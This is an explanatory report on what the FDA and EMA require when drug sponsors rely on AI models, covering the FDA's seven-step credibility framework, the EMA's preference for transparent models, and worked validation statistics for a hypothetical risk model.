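# What regulators of drug development demand from explanations of AI models

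## How AI evidence reaches a drug regulator, and three things an explanation can mean

Before a company may sell a new medicine, a public authority has to agree that the evidence supports it. In the United States that authority is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the European Union the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses the evidence, and the European Commission then issues the licence. Both agencies ask whether the drug works in a stated group of patients, whether its benefits outweigh its harms, and whether the company can make it to a constant quality. Companies now answer parts of these questions with AI models, and the agencies have had to decide what they need to know about a model before they rely on it. The FDA had handled more than 500 submissions with AI components since 2016 by the time it published its first draft guidance on AI in drug development, in January 2025.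 (An executive order of September 2026 told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so both terms now occur on the website of the FDA (2026).)

### What a company submits, and where AI comes in

The company that runs the trials and applies for approval is called the sponsor. Its application is large, and different specialists review different parts. In a fairly ordinary example, Acadia Pharmaceuticals applied to the FDA in July 2022 for approval of trofinetide, a drug for the rare genetic disorder Rett syndrome. Separate teams examined the manufacturing, the animal toxicology, the drug's passage through the body and the clinical trials. Eight months later, two senior FDA physicians weighed the benefits against the risks and recommended approval (Jawidzik and Buracchio, 2023, *Summary Memorandum*).

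Computer predictions already had a small part in that file. Four compounds could have leached into the medicine at doses high enough to raise concern about DNA damage. Acadia ruled out such damage using published evidence and software that predicts toxicity from chemical structure, and the FDA's computational toxicologists confirmed the result.

The EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) follows a medicine from the laboratory onwards, and AI can be used at almost any stage. A model that searches for promising molecules need not concern a regulator much, since a bad one mostly hurts its developer. Toxicology models need more care because they may replace some animal experiments, and their predictions can shape the first trial in humans. During clinical trials, a model may help to choose participants or doses, or process the data behind the primary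 endpoint, the main measure of whether the trial succeeds. Manufacturers may use AI to control a production process or to decide whether a finished batch can be released. Once the drug is on the market, companies can use AI to sort reports of side effects and look for new dangers among them.

The EMA uses the term "high patient risk" where a model's errors could injure someone, and "high regulatory impact" where they could distort the agency's decision. One can be present without the other. For example, a model that sets doses in a small early trial may endanger patients even if the trial later has little effect on the agency's decision.

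### Rules, guidance and qualification

Statutes and regulations are binding, but agency guidance only describes how the agency currently thinks a company can comply with them. The company may take another approach that also meets the law. In *Clinical Pharmacology Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2016), the FDA explains that "should" marks a recommendation and that only a cited statute or regulation creates a duty. The FDA's 2025 draft on AI, which sets out a seven-step assessment of a model, is also non-binding. So is the EMA's reflection paper, which the page *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the medicinal product lifecycle* presents as the agency's current thinking. Guidance also depends on the people who write it. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that high-level turnover at the FDA had made the pace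 of its AI strategy uncertain.

A regulator qualifies a method by formally accepting it for a stated context of use, meaning a specific role and scope in answering a specific question. Sponsors can then use the method in many drug programmes without justifying it again, but acceptance for one context does not carry over to another. If a trial relies on an unqualified model where patient risk or regulatory impact is high, the EMA may ask the sponsor for the full architecture, the development logs, the training data and a description of every step of data processing.

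### Mechanism, validation and provenance

Suppose a new drug causes a sudden, dangerous fall in blood pressure in about one trial participant in 25. The sponsor trains a model on data from earlier trials to compute the probability of this reaction from a participant's age, blood tests and other medicines. Participants whose probability is above a threshold will stay in hospital after the first dose, and everyone else will go home. A reviewer who asks the sponsor to explain this model could be asking for an account of its mechanism, for validation or for provenance.

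*Mechanism* is an account of the internal computation by which a model gets from input to output. The reviewer might learn that high scores come mainly from poor kidney function in combination with a certain heart medicine, which a pharmacologist would find believable. Or she might learn that the score depends heavily on which laboratory analysed the blood, because one laboratory in the earlier trials happened to serve the sickest patients. That would be a strong reason to distrust the model anywhere else. But she would not learn how often the model is right. Nor would she learn whether poor kidney function causes the reaction or merely accompanies it, since the account concerns the model and leaves the patient's body unexplained. (For a drug, "mechanism" means how it acts in the body.)

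*Validation* is evidence from independent data that a model performs well enough for a stated use. Suppose the sponsor freezes the model, runs it on 1,000 new participants and keeps all of them in hospital regardless of their score. Forty have the reaction. The model had flagged 188 people, including 38 of the 40, so it would have sent 812 people home, two of whom would have had the reaction there. The reviewer can weigh those two missed cases against the danger of the reaction. Plain accuracy would not let her do that, and it would make the model look worse than a worthless one. The model is right about 848 participants, while one that never flags anybody is right about 960.

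Even a good validation result has limits. With only 40 reactions, the data are consistent with a miss rate anywhere from under 1% to about 17%. The result also doesn't explain why the model missed two reactions or show how well it would work for patients unlike the 1,000 in the validation data.

The EMA points out that the word "validation" causes confusion because machine learning and drug development use it differently. In machine learning, developers use a validation dataset to choose between versions of a model while they are still building it. Drug developers use "validation" for a check that comes after the model is built, which is closer to the final test on held-out data in machine learning. The EMA wants developers to run that test once. If the model fails and they improve it, they need a completely new test set.

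*Provenance* is a traceable record of where the data came from, how people processed them, and how the developers built and changed the model. The reviewer can use it to check that the 1,000 participants were new to the model. Clinical databases can overlap without anyone noticing, and a model developed with data from some of the test patients will look better than it is. She can also find out who decided which episodes counted as the dangerous reaction, whether the sponsor dropped participants with missing blood tests, and whether the version under test is the one the hospitals will run. The EMA wants sponsors to document the sources and every later step, from cleaning to annotation, "in a detailed and fully traceable manner", though even flawless records do not guarantee a useful model.

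A validation result is worth little without provenance, because leaked data could have produced the 38 out of 40. It can be credible without an account of mechanism, at least for patients who resemble those in the test. Much of the disagreement about black boxes in medicine is about how close that resemblance must be.

### What the EMA means by its words

The EMA's glossary defines interpretability, explainability and transparency separately, although the words are nearly synonyms in everyday speech. A system is interpretable if a human user can trace its "exact behaviour and output" in an understandable way. It is explainable if it can provide explanations, "often indirect" ones, for its actions. It is transparent if it is possible to "fully trace information flow within a model".

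The last definition does not depend on whether a company discloses its model. A company that published every parameter of a huge neural network would be transparent in the ordinary sense, but the EMA describes such architectures as non-transparent. A points score with six inputs would meet the definition even if the company kept it secret.

Explainability, as the glossary defines it, requires only an indirect account, whereas people usually expect an explanation to give the real reason for a decision. The reflection paper names two methods of feature attribution, SHAP and LIME, which assign each input a share of the credit for one output. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the black box around a single case, and the user studies that model instead. For one participant in the blood-pressure trial, it might show that kidney function raised the score, but not how the original model computed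 the score. A model can therefore be explainable without being interpretable, and only interpretability and transparency, in the EMA's senses, come close to revealing the model's mechanism. However, the agency does not keep its terms entirely separate, since it glosses "transparent" as "interpretable" where it states a preference for transparent models.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to supply the missing account for neural networks too complicated to read directly. They look for the internal features and computations that produce a network's outputs, for instance with sparse autoencoders, which re-express the network's activity in terms of a few features at a time. They can then alter a feature and see whether the output changes as they expected. In the example, they would look for something inside the model that tracks kidney function, and for evidence that the score depends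 on it.

### Approved drugs that nobody can explain

Regulators do not require an explanation of how a drug itself works. They base approval on trials, and US law explicitly allows for unknown mechanisms. Under 21 CFR 201.57(c)(13)(i)(A) (FDA, 2017), a company must summarise on the label what is known about how the drug works in humans. If the mechanism is unknown, the company must state that on the label. In accompanying guidance, the FDA warns companies against speculating, because claims about untested mechanisms may mislead.

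Lithium is the classic example of a drug that doctors use without knowing how it works. Psychiatrists have treated bipolar disorder with it for decades, and the label the FDA approved in December 2018 still gives its mood-stabilising mechanism as "unknown".

Trofinetide is a recent example, and its file contains more of the reasoning. Laboratory tests found no significant binding to any target. Acadia suggested that the drug improves the connections between nerve cells, but results in a mouse model of the disease only partly supported this, and the animals' movement and breathing did not change. Jawidzik and Buracchio called the mechanism "unclear" and based their recommendation mainly on a randomised trial of 187 girls and women, with a smaller dose-finding study as confirmation. After 12 weeks, scores on a 90-point symptom questionnaire had fallen by 4.9 points with the drug and 1.7 with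 placebo.

The FDA did object to the questionnaire in Acadia's plans. Its reviewers doubted that a small change in the score would matter to patients, and they recommended adding a second main measure, the clinician's overall impression of improvement, which also favoured the drug. The lack of a known mechanism did not hold up approval. The EMA's *Daybu (trofinetide)* (2026), an overview for the public, likewise describes how the drug works as "unclear". The agency judged the improvements small but relevant for such a serious disorder, and the drug received EU authorisation in August 2026.

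Although nobody can explain how the drug works, the FDA's reviewers used a partial understanding of the body to approve it for children younger than any in the main trial. The trial enrolled nobody under five, and the EU authorisation starts at that age, but the FDA approved the drug from the age of two. Its reviewers had drug-exposure and safety data from 13 children under five. For effectiveness, they relied on the similarity of the disease in both age groups and assumed that the same exposure would have a similar effect.

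### Should a black-box model get the same treatment?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that where knowledge of causes is as patchy and unreliable as it is in medicine, careful testing is a better ground for trust than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and a good clinician's judgement about an individual patient is often as opaque as a neural network. Plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials proved them wrong. London warns that a general preference for simpler but less accurate models will lead to deaths. He would have regulators treat a model much as they treat a drug, approving it for specific tasks on which tests have established its accuracy.

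London applies this to an example his opponents often use. A neural network trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent those with asthma straight to intensive care. Critics took this as proof that doctors must be able to see how such models work. London answers that the prediction was correct for patients who receive standard care. He argues that it becomes dangerous only if someone uses it to answer a different question, such as who can safely go without intensive care, so he would forbid untested uses.

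I think the strongest reply is that the point holds for drugs, but models are not enough like drugs for it to apply to them. A tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, and a randomised trial establishes that the molecule caused the benefit. Testing a model's predictive accuracy shows only that certain patterns held in the test data. Those patterns may depend on a laboratory's equipment or on how local doctors treat patients, and they can change while the model stays the same.

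A rule against untested uses helps only if someone notices that the use has changed. In the pneumonia case, the hospital could have altered its admissions policy without modifying the software. People who know what the model relies on have a chance to anticipate the failure.

London partly answers this by asking for tests on data from varied settings, prospective trials that measure what happens to patients, and repeated checks after deployment. These would catch many failures, though checks after deployment catch a failure only after it has begun. The argument for explanations is therefore strongest where a model works far from its test conditions or where one miss could kill, and weakest where errors are found quickly and do little harm. It also supports less than its defenders sometimes want, because an explanation helps only if it is true of the model, and an indirect one may not be.

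Blackman reaches a similar conclusion in a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, finding the case against black boxes that act autonomously compelling but not applicable to every medical AI system that lacks an explanation. In the blood-pressure trial, the sponsor could keep every participant in hospital and use the score only to decide whom the nurses check most often. A reviewer could accept an opaque model for that use on modest evidence. If the score alone decides who goes home, nobody is watching the two people in the 812, and the reviewer has good reason to ask for much more evidence.

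## The FDA's seven-step test of an AI model's credibility

How much evidence a model needs when its score alone decides who goes home is a question the FDA took up in January 2025. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft guidance that takes a sponsor through seven steps, and one of its two worked examples is almost the same as the blood-pressure trial:

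1. Define the question of interest.
2. Define the model's context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

Credibility here means trust, built up from evidence, in a model's *performance* for one context of use. Knowing exactly how the model computes its output is neither necessary nor sufficient for credibility in this sense, so even a thoroughly opaque model could be highly credible.

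### What falls inside the draft

The draft applies when a company uses AI to produce information or data that support a regulatory decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery. It also excludes AI used only to make a company more efficient, such as by allocating staff or drafting the application, provided this does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study.

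The FDA's exclusion of drug discovery is easy to defend, because a molecule that a model proposes goes through the same laboratory tests and trials as any other, and a bad one will probably fail there. But if a trial participant is wrongly sent home because of a model's error, no later test protects that person.

Tala Fakhouri, who worked on AI policy at the FDA before moving to the consultancy Parexel, gave examples of what the test does and doesn't cover at a legal conference reported by Eglovitch (2025), in *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity*. Predicting how a protein folds is out of scope, while a trial endpoint that AI derives from patient data is in scope. Tools that help to run a trial or a factory are harder to classify, because they may never appear in an application but FDA inspectors can still ask about them. Fakhouri called this the "tricky" part and wanted more guidance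 on it.

### Rating the risk: Drug A and the vials of Drug B

The FDA's clinical example is a hypothetical Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after dosing, but the results showed that some had a low risk of the reaction. The sponsor now wants to send low-risk participants home, so the question of interest in step 1 is which participants count as low risk.

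The manufacturing example concerns Drug B, an injectable medicine in vials that hold several doses. The manufacturer wants an AI system to inspect images of every vial and find any that contain the wrong volume. The question is whether the vials meet the volume specification.

In step 2 the sponsor describes what the model will do and what other evidence will help to answer the question. The Drug A model predicts each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and no other evidence affects the decision. For Drug B, there is evidence besides the model's output, because staff also measure the volume in a sample of vials from each batch before release.

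Step 3 turns these descriptions into a rating. *Model influence* is the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence, and *decision consequence* is how serious the outcome would be if the decision were wrong. The sponsor rates the two separately, basing decision consequence on the severity and probability of harm, regardless of the model's role. The FDA then combines the ratings in a matrix, where *model risk* increases with either one.

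For Drug A, the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high, so model risk is high. The decision rests on the model alone, and a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction where nobody can treat it. For Drug B, the consequence is also high because a wrong volume can lead to medication errors, for example when a nurse cannot draw up the labelled amount. But the separate measurements reduce the model's influence to low, so model risk is medium.

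The model risk rating does not depend on whether anyone understands the model. The FDA states that model risk is "not risk intrinsic to the model", so a deep neural network and a simple points score would receive the same rating if they did the same job.

The influence rating depends on how well the other evidence would catch the model's mistakes, and in the vial example a small sample would often miss them. Suppose that 1% of the vials in a batch contain too little, the model passes all the underfilled ones, and staff measure 20 vials. The chance that those 20 include at least one underfilled vial is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A small sample can show that the filling machine has the right setting, but it is a poor check on a system meant to find the occasional bad vial. The FDA's example gives no sample size, but a reviewer of a real application would need one before agreeing that the model's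 influence was low.

### What the sponsor has to describe in step 4

The risk rating determines how much the sponsor must do next. The FDA may ask for very little for some low-risk models, but for a high-risk model like Drug A's, it may ask for everything on a long list and more. The sponsor puts its answers into a credibility assessment plan, which the FDA strongly encourages it to discuss with the agency before running the test.

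The table sorts the items on that list by the demand each mainly serves. This is an interpretation, since the FDA groups them by stage of development.

| What the sponsor describes | Demand it mainly serves |
|---|---|
| The model's inputs and outputs | Provenance |
| Architecture and parameters | Mechanism if the model is simple, otherwise provenance |
| Input variables, how the developers selected them, and the loss function | Provenance |
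| Reasons for choosing this kind of model | Provenance |
| Sources, processing, labelling and storage of the development data | Provenance |
| How the developers divided those data and used each part | Provenance |
| Why the development data suit the context of use | Provenance |
| Training method, settings, safeguards against overfitting, ensembles and calibration | Provenance |
| Any pre-trained model, where it came from and what data went into it | Provenance |
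| Performance during training | Provenance, because the data are not independent |
| Software quality control, code checks and version tracking | Provenance |
| Source of the test data and their independence from the development data | Provenance, on which validation depends |
| How the correct answers in the test data were obtained, and how reliable they are | Validation |
| How closely the test data resemble the context of use | Validation |
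| Agreement between predictions and observations in the test data, with confidence intervals | Validation |
| Uncertainty of the predictions | Validation |
| Why the evaluation method suits the model and its use | Validation |
| Joint performance of person and model, where a person uses the output | Validation |
| Limitations and possible biases | Validation, though knowledge of the mechanism could help |

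Most items on the list concern provenance. Fewer concern validation, but these matter more because they provide the only evidence of how well the finished model performs on new cases. The request about the joint performance of the model and its user applies to tools such as AIM-NASH, an EMA-qualified tool that helps pathologists read liver biopsies.

Only the architecture and parameters come close to describing how the model works. If the Drug A model were a formula with six inputs, its parameters would be six weights and a constant, and a reviewer could calculate any participant's score by hand. For a network with ten million weights, the same request would give her ten million numbers. These would specify the computation completely, but she would learn almost nothing from them about why one participant scored higher than another.

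The draft's request for "model features" can also mislead readers from interpretability research. The FDA defines a feature as a measurable property of an object or event, such as a participant's age or a laboratory value, so the request is about the model's inputs rather than features inside the network.

### Does the FDA ask how a model reaches its conclusions?

One passage in the background section comes close. In it, the FDA acknowledges that it may be difficult to understand both how developers made a model and how the model arrives at its conclusions. The FDA says this may call for "methodological transparency", and gives the example of a submission that details the methods and processes used to develop the model. Such a submission addresses the first difficulty but not the second, because even a complete history of a network's development does not reveal what the network computes.

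The rest of the text supports this reading. The words "interpretability" and "explainability" do not appear in any of the seven steps. Where the FDA asks for "an explanation of each model used", it then lists items such as inputs, outputs and architecture.

In a footnote on bias, the FDA warns that training can make a model recognise peculiarities of certain groups of patients that have little to do with anatomy, physiology or disease in general. This fault resembles that of the blood-pressure model that had learned which laboratory analysed the samples, and an account of the model's mechanism could expose it. The FDA instead recommends managing and describing the data carefully, which would help a reviewer suspect the fault but not confirm that a particular model had it.

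In the draft, the FDA counts "any evidence that could support the credibility" of an output as credibility evidence, so a sponsor could submit an analysis of the model's internal workings. For a high-risk model, the agency could also request such an analysis as additional information. But the FDA doesn't indicate what a good analysis would contain or how much weight it would carry.

The Association of Clinical Research Organizations (ACRO), whose members run trials for drug companies, asked the FDA to state that transparency requires neither interpretability nor explainability. ACRO (2025) accepted in its comment on the draft that sponsors should disclose their data, their methods and the relationship between inputs and outputs. It also quoted the FDA as writing that "model transparency may be necessary", but the draft's wording is "methodological transparency", which is a narrower demand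 and already close to what ACRO wanted.

But ACRO also asked the FDA to define transparency in line with Occam's razor, the principle that favours simpler explanations and, in ACRO's account, simpler models. A company that followed this advice would often have a model its reviewers could read.

### Drug A with numbers

The FDA stops both examples after step 3 because the right tests depend on the details of a development programme. To illustrate how the later steps might go, suppose the sponsor of Drug A tests its finished model on 400 participants whose data it did not use in development. All of them stay in hospital, whatever their score, and 40 have the reaction.

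| | Reaction | No reaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 39 | 61 | 100 |
| Rated low risk | 1 | 299 | 300 |
| Total | 40 | 360 | 400 |

The model's sensitivity, the share of reactions it catches, is 39/40, or 97.5%. Its missed-reaction rate, the share of people rated low risk who react, is 1/300, or 0.33%. If the sponsor had chosen 300 people at random to go home, about 30 would have reacted.

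The FDA wants a confidence interval with every such estimate. An exact 95% interval contains the true rates that would not make the observed result too surprising. For the missed-reaction rate, the upper limit is the rate *p* at which a group of 300 would have one reaction or none only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ + 300*p*(1 − *p*)²⁹⁹ = 0.025

Solving this gives an upper limit of 1.84%. The lower limit is 0.008%, the rate at which one or more reactions would occur only 2.5% of the time. The same method applied to the 40 reactions gives an interval for sensitivity of 86.8% to 99.9%, so the model might miss as few as one reaction in a thousand or more than one in eight.

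The FDA's draft doesn't set a threshold for whether this is good enough. It says only that acceptance criteria should be stricter for high-risk models. Suppose the FDA and the sponsor had agreed in advance that the data must rule out a reaction rate above 1% among people sent home. The model would fail that test because, although the estimated rate is 0.33%, the upper limit is 1.84%. For every 1,000 people sent home, the best estimate is that three would react, but the data are compatible with 18.

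The test could not have succeeded, because even if none of the 300 had reacted, the upper limit would still have been 1.22%. The sponsor would need at least 368 people rated low risk if none of them reacted, or 555 if one did. Since three-quarters of participants were rated low risk here, finding 555 such people would require testing 740. The sponsor and the FDA could have worked this out before anyone took the drug, which is a good reason to discuss the plan early.

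The missed-reaction rate also depends on the patients. Suppose the new trial enrols sicker people, 20% of whom react instead of 10%. If the model catches the same share of reactions and wrongly flags the same share of people who do not react, the missed-reaction rate among people sent home rises from 0.33% to 0.75%. The sponsor therefore has to show that its test data resemble the context of use.

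An account of the mechanism would not narrow either interval, because that requires more participants. But it might help with the one person the model missed. If that person took an unusual medicine and the account showed that the model ignored it, the sponsor could exclude everyone who takes it. Statistics from a single case cannot show whether the miss came from such a flaw or from chance.

Step 6 requires the sponsor to report any departure from the plan along with the results. For Drug A, the most important departure to check for would be a change to the threshold between low and high risk. If the sponsor moved the threshold after seeing who reacted, it could reduce the reported number of missed reactions to one without improving the model, and the intervals above would no longer be valid.

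### What happens if the evidence falls short

In step 7, the sponsor or the FDA may conclude that the evidence is too weak for the model risk. The FDA lists five possible outcomes, all of which would be available to the sponsor of Drug A.

It could reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence. A doctor might examine everyone rated low risk and repeat a blood test six hours after the dose. If this caught half of the reactions the model misses, the upper limit would fall from 1.84% to about 0.92%, inside the agreed 1%. (The sponsor would have to show that it really did catch half.)

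The sponsor could also strengthen the assessment with a larger test, or strengthen the model with additional development data. But retraining the model would require a new test set.

Another option is to add controls that limit the harm. Participants could go home with a wearable monitor and stay within a short drive of the hospital. Just as many would react, but more of them would receive treatment in time.

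If none of this seemed promising, the sponsor could change the modelling approach, perhaps to a simple model whose workings a reviewer can follow, although the FDA does not give that as a reason for changing. Finally, either the sponsor or the FDA could decide that the model is inadequate for this use. The sponsor would then keep everybody in hospital, or revise the context of use so that the score only determines who receives the closest attention.

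None of the FDA's five proposals involves finding out why the model fails. Extra blood tests and wearable monitors would leave it as opaque as before. Leaving the failure unexplained is reasonable for a one-day hospital stay, because there are practical ways to catch a mistake. It would be less satisfactory if there were no second check and no simpler substitute for the model's task.

The FDA takes a similar approach to models that remain in use for years, such as those in factories. It wants manufacturers to monitor performance, decide in advance what will trigger a new test, and report changes that affect how well the model works. Riskier models should be monitored more closely. ACRO objected to a remark about "the evolving nature of AI models", pointing out that many models are locked and do not evolve.

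### An engineering standard behind the framework

In a footnote, the FDA traces the first three steps (the question of interest, the context of use and the assessment of model risk) to V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) for computer models of medical devices. V&V stands for verification, which means checking whether the software solves its equations correctly, and validation, which means checking whether the results agree with reality.

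ASME developed the standard for physics-based models, such as a simulation of the stresses in an artificial hip. Engineers build these models from the laws of mechanics. They may use the wrong friction coefficient or too coarse a grid, but they know what the model is computing because they wrote its equations.

The FDA may have no separate step for mechanism partly because its risk assessment came from a framework for physics-based models. Such a framework can take the mechanism for granted and focus on whether the predictions are good enough. When the FDA applied the same risk assessment to neural networks, it added long lists of questions about data and training, which a physics-based model would hardly need, but nothing to replace the equations that describe the mechanism in a physics-based model.

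This approach had reached drug development before the FDA's draft on AI. ACRO asked the FDA to cite a 2020 paper by Kuemmel and colleagues, which considered a credibility framework for models that simulate how a drug moves through the organs. A pharmacologist can also inspect the structure of those models, which have compartments for organs such as the liver or the kidneys and rates of flow between them.

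The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common technical guidelines, uses nearly the same vocabulary in M15, its guideline on model-informed drug development. Under M15, a sponsor also states its question and the context of use, then assesses the model risk from the model's influence and the consequences of a wrong decision. M15 is mainly useful for the quantitative models that companies use to choose doses and plan trials. The FDA's draft covers the problems of machine learning, such as the independence of test data, in much more detail. A company that uses machine learning to select a dose could describe the model's role in much the same words under either document, but it would find most of the questions about training in the FDA's draft.

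### How many submissions, and what companies said about the draft

The FDA already has a good deal of experience with such models, though its figures are hard to reconcile. An official counted three submissions with AI or machine-learning components in 2018 and 170 in 2022, as Eglovitch (2023) reported in *FDA sees rapid uptick in drug and biologic submissions with AI/ML components*. The agency announced a total of more than 500 with the draft, but its official notice in the Federal Register (FDA, 2025), which has the same title as the draft, referred to "over 300". The FDA's undated web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* attributes the figure of over 500 to the agency's drug centre alone, for 2016 to 2023.

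An official quoted in *FDA officials* (Eglovitch, 2025) said the drug centre's total had passed 1,000 by October 2025. That total included 248 applications in 2024 for permission to test a drug in people. But two months later, Fakhouri gave a figure of over 800. At a Drug Information Association (DIA) meeting in June 2026, Anindita Saha of the FDA's device centre gave a figure of more than 1,000 for drugs and biological products together (Eglovitch, 2026, *DIA*). The total has clearly grown, but none of these figures shows how many models carried high risk or how many the FDA turned down.

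Saha said companies had asked "loud and clear" for practical examples. ACRO wanted anonymised cases of both successful and failed models from real submissions, including cases in which a person checks the output. Asked a similar question, Saha said that some of the information is confidential and that the agency is looking for the best way to share the rest.

The trade groups broadly supported the framework. *Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA's AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2025) summarised their objections, which mostly concerned how to apply it. PhRMA, which represents large drug companies, asked for definitions of "model" and "validation". The FDA uses "tuning" for the machine-learning sense of "validation", which avoids the confusion that the EMA warned of, but it never defines "validation" itself. PhRMA and ACRO also asked how to assess several models that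 work together. If one model reads a scan and another uses the reading to set a dose, a small error in the first could cause a large one in the second, and rating each model's risk separately might not reveal it.

The biotechnology group BIO pointed out that sponsors often rent models from outside vendors without full access to them, which may be the most serious practical difficulty. Such a sponsor could still validate the model by running it on new patients, but could not supply much of the provenance that step 4 calls for. BIO asked the FDA to find a way for vendors to give the agency confidential information directly, and to exempt models with little or no risk from the credibility plan and report.

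The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy questioned what the FDA's draft means by risk. Both of the FDA's examples involve danger to patients, but the draft's scope suggests that the reliability of the evidence matters too. A model that misreads scans from a completed trial might lead the FDA to approve a useless drug without harming any trial participant. The EMA has separate terms for danger to patients and the danger of unreliable evidence, and the FDA's matrix would be clearer with an example of the latter.

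The Critical Path Institute, a non-profit that works on methods for drug development, asked how the framework applies to generative AI. The draft contains no worked example involving generative AI. But the agency has since sought comments on a "competency-based approach" for medical devices, as RAPS reported in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

### Still a draft

As of December 2026 the FDA has not issued a final version of the guidance. Its page for the guidance labels it a draft and "Not for implementation". Saha said in June 2026 that the agency was working to finalise it and had received over 1,400 comments, according to a second report from the DIA meeting by Eglovitch (2026). Al-Faruque had counted "more than 100" in April 2025. The FDA accepts comments at any time, so the total could have grown, but the gap is so large that the two figures may refer to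 different things, such as whole letters and the separate points in them.

The agency has published ten general principles for AI with the EMA. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a further document it plans on software assurance for AI systems in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations, which could settle some of the cases Fakhouri found tricky. Commissioner Marty Makary and the chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, have left the agency, but Bilodeau reported that the acting commissioner still considered AI a top priority. The FDA has since appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI, RAPS reported in *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*. Until the agency finishes the guidance, sponsors can use the seven steps to prepare for a meeting with its reviewers, but they still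 have to work out at that meeting how much evidence is enough.

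## The EMA's conditions for accepting a black-box model

The FDA's draft expresses no preference between transparent models, which reviewers can read, and black boxes, which they cannot. But the EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) says that developers should use transparent models. A black box "may be acceptable" if developers can substantiate that transparent models show "unsatisfactory performance or robustness". A robust model keeps working when conditions change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner.

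### How bad must the transparent model be?

"Unsatisfactory" is a stricter condition than "worse". Suppose that in the blood-pressure trial a simple points score catches 90% of reactions and a neural network catches 97%. If the sponsor and the agency had agreed that 90% was enough, the points score would be satisfactory. On a literal reading, the sponsor would then have no ground for using the network, even though the points score would miss 70 more people than the network for every 1,000 who have the reaction. If they had agreed on 95%, the points score would be unsatisfactory and the sponsor could use the network. Whether a black-box model is acceptable therefore depends heavily on the required level of performance, which the EMA encourages developers to fix in advance.

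The EMA may not intend such a strict reading. In its consultation draft, *Reflection paper on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), the agency preferred transparent models "everything else being equal", which would make transparency a tie-breaker between equally good models. The final version omits those words, but Gabriel Westman still used them in a 2025 presentation, *AI in clinical trials*. Westman heads AI at the Swedish Medical Products Agency and belongs to the EMA working party that led work on the paper.

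The EMA doesn't specify how to show that transparent models fall short. A developer who has already built a neural network has little reason to build a good points-based score to compare it with, and could easily build a bad one. A convincing comparison would use the same data and the same test for both models, and tune them with similar effort.

Either an interpretable model or a black-box model may perform better. EFPIA's *AI Across the Medicines Lifecycle* (2025), a set of case studies from the European drug industry's federation, describes a company that wanted to generate artificial patient data. The company tried decision trees, Bayesian networks and transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots. The trees did particularly well and were also easy to follow, although the federation gives no scores for the three.

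### What the sponsor of a black box has to supply

A company that meets this condition must give the EMA a general rationale for using the model, a detailed account of its architecture, and the results from training, tuning and testing. It must also write a plan in advance for monitoring the model and managing the risks of its opacity. The EMA recommends that companies discuss all this with it, either when seeking qualification or through scientific advice, a procedure in which the agency answers a company's questions about its development plans.

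Most of these items concern provenance or validation. The "underlying general rationale" might come closer to mechanism, but the EMA leaves its meaning open. It could be the reason for choosing a neural network, or a medical reason to expect the inputs to predict the output, such as a pharmacologist's view that poor kidney function makes the reaction more likely. Even a medical reason would be a claim about the body, and the network might be using something else to make its predictions.

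For the test results, the EMA prefers measures that stay informative when one outcome is rare. Its example is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines true and false positives (TP, FP) with true and false negatives (TN, FN):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The coefficient is 1 for a perfect model and about 0 for random guessing. In the test of Drug A, the model caught 39 of 40 reactions and wrongly flagged 61 of the other 360 participants, so its coefficient is 11,600/20,785, or 0.56. A model that never flagged anyone would be more accurate, but its coefficient would be 0 by convention.

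The coefficient doesn't reflect which kind of error is worse, though. With a stricter threshold, the same model might catch only 30 reactions and wrongly flag only 10 people. Its coefficient would rise to 0.72, but the number of people sent home who then have a dangerous reaction would rise from one to ten. This supports the EMA's further advice to set performance thresholds that relate to the context of use and the level of risk.

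The monitoring plan has to cover the period after the test. The EMA suggests that staff regularly classify a sample of cases by hand, so they notice when the model starts to drift. The company should also list the ways the model is likely to fail, the consequences of a wrong prediction, and the steps for suspending or withdrawing the model.

Finally, the EMA wants developers to use explainability methods "whenever possible", to help people review and monitor the black box. For tabular data, these include the feature-attribution methods SHAP and LIME, applied both to the whole model and to individual predictions during use. For images, developers should supply maps of the areas that most affected the output, to verify that the model used a relevant part of the image. A model with all these analyses still counts as a black box. The EMA doesn't set a standard for a good explanation or say what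 should happen if a map highlights the wrong part of a scan.

### Why the EMA has two risk labels

In the 2023 draft, the EMA used the term "high-risk". Health Action International (2023), a non-profit that campaigns on access to medicines, complained that the agency had not defined it. The EMA received 1,342 comments from 66 organisations and other respondents, and in the final version it replaced the term with "high patient risk" and "high regulatory impact". *EMA adopts reflection paper on AI/ML in drug development* (Al-Faruque, 2024) attributes the change to the EU's AI Act, which had meanwhile acquired its own legal definition of high-risk AI.

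Both labels apply to a model that helps doctors choose patients or doses for an approved medicine. The EMA wants such a product to come with a fallback treatment strategy in case the technology fails.

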